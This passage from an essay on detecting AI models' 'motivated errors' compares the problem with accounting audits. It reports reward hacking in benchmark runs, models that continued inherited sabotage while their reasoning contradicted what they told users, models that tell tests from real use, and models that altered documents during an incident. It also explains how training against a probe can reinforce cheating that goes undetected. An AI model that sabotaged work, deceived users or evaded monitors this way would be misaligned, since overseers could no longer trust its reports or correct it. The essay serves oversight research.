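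Flags are more likely to be right when the fault is more common. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three leading open-weight models on three benchmarks. At a base rate of 50%, the same judge's flags would be right about 99% of the time. However, Goodfire's definition is broad enough to include runs in which the model recognised an evaluation, reasoned about hidden tests or copied a solution from memory, and some of those runs may have involved no error. A developer should decide which fault an indicator is meant to detect before estimating that fault's base rate.

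AISI also gave each model a task history in which another model had reasoned about sabotage and started to carry it out. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning contradicted what it told users, compared with 5% to 8% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

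A model may rarely inherit a task in that state, so those figures aren't base rates for ordinary work. They are most useful for deciding what to check. A company whose agents take over one another's tasks, for example, has a reason to check handovers more often than other work.

The absence of spontaneous sabotage is less reassuring because AISI found that all the models could reliably distinguish its test scenarios from real use when asked to. This doesn't show that they did so unprompted or changed their behaviour as a result, but the measured rate of sabotage may not apply outside the test.

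### Why training on an indicator can spoil it

Once an indicator works, a developer will be tempted to train the model until the indicator stops appearing. Suppose a motivated error earns a model 1 point because it fools the grader, while an honest answer to the same hard task earns nothing. The developer adds a penalty of 2 points whenever a probe detects the error, which it does 60% of the time. The average rewards are then

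honest answer: 0

error that the probe can detect: 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.2

error that the probe can't detect: 1.

The penalty makes a detectable error score worse than an honest answer, but an undetectable error still scores best. If the model ever produces one, training will reinforce it, even if the model has no information about the probe, because training changes the weights in whatever direction raises the reward. If the model never produces one during training, the penalty may work as intended and make the model honest. The probe reads low in both cases, so the developer can no longer use it to distinguish them.

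Research on unlearning, in which developers train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, suggests that training can hide a problem without removing it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that had supposedly forgotten hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. Those methods weren't aimed at motivated error, but training could realistically conceal it in the same way.

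Developers can hold some indicators back from training to check whether a model has stopped making motivated errors. Suppose two independent indicators each catch 60 of 100 known motivated errors, and the developer trains against only the first. If the model stops making the errors, both counts should fall together. If the first falls to 5 and the second stays at 55, the model is still making the errors and has only stopped showing the sign that the first indicator detects.

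This requires the two indicators to measure different things. Two probes trained on the same labelled examples would probably fail together, while a probe and a tamper-proof log probably wouldn't. A held-back indicator also becomes less reliable each time the developer rejects a version of the model because of it and trains another, since the version that passes is a little more likely to be one that the indicator misses. A handful of such decisions applies far less selection pressure than thousands of training steps, so a developer can use a held-back indicator to decide whether to release a model, as long as it does so rarely.

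The drawback of holding an indicator back is that the developer knowingly leaves its best information out of training. If the model is cheating on half its tasks, ignoring this would reinforce the cheating. Goodfire suggests less direct uses, such as pausing a run when the model is cheating, or finding and repairing the broken or impossible tasks that encourage it. Repairing a task removes the reward for cheating without rewarding the model for cheating undetected.

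### Where the comparison with accounting fails

The accounting research's findings on rare faults and on authors who adapt carry over best. In other ways, a developer is much better placed than an auditor. Besides reversing a model's stake, the developer can compare the model with an earlier version of itself, which an auditor cannot do with a company's finance director. Shone and Dunlap matched the individual neurons of a further-trained model with those of the version it came from, which helped an auditing agent find behaviours that the training had secretly introduced.

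Developers can also create the cases they need, whereas fraud researchers depend on real cases and miss the ones nobody caught. Treutlein and colleagues knew which of their five models were saboteurs because they had trained them. But they couldn't know whether a saboteur made in a few days of training resembles one that develops by accident over a long training run.

An auditor has some advantages too. Banks, landlords and customers keep their own records of their dealings with a company, whereas an AI agent may work entirely inside systems that it can alter unless its developer arranges otherwise. Auditors examine the year's actual transactions, and managers know that an audit is coming whatever they do. Much of the evidence about AI models comes from staged situations, and a model that recognises them can behave well in them and misbehave in real work. Because companies differ from one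 another, missing a fraud at one doesn't affect an auditor's other clients, but a motivated tendency that a developer misses in a model is present in every copy in use.

Investigators can rerun a model only if it is still available. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was an internal research model, and METR couldn't query it afterwards. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. As far as the published accounts show, nobody examined the model's internal activity during the incident or later, so the investigators had to work from documents that the models under investigation had written and, in places, altered.
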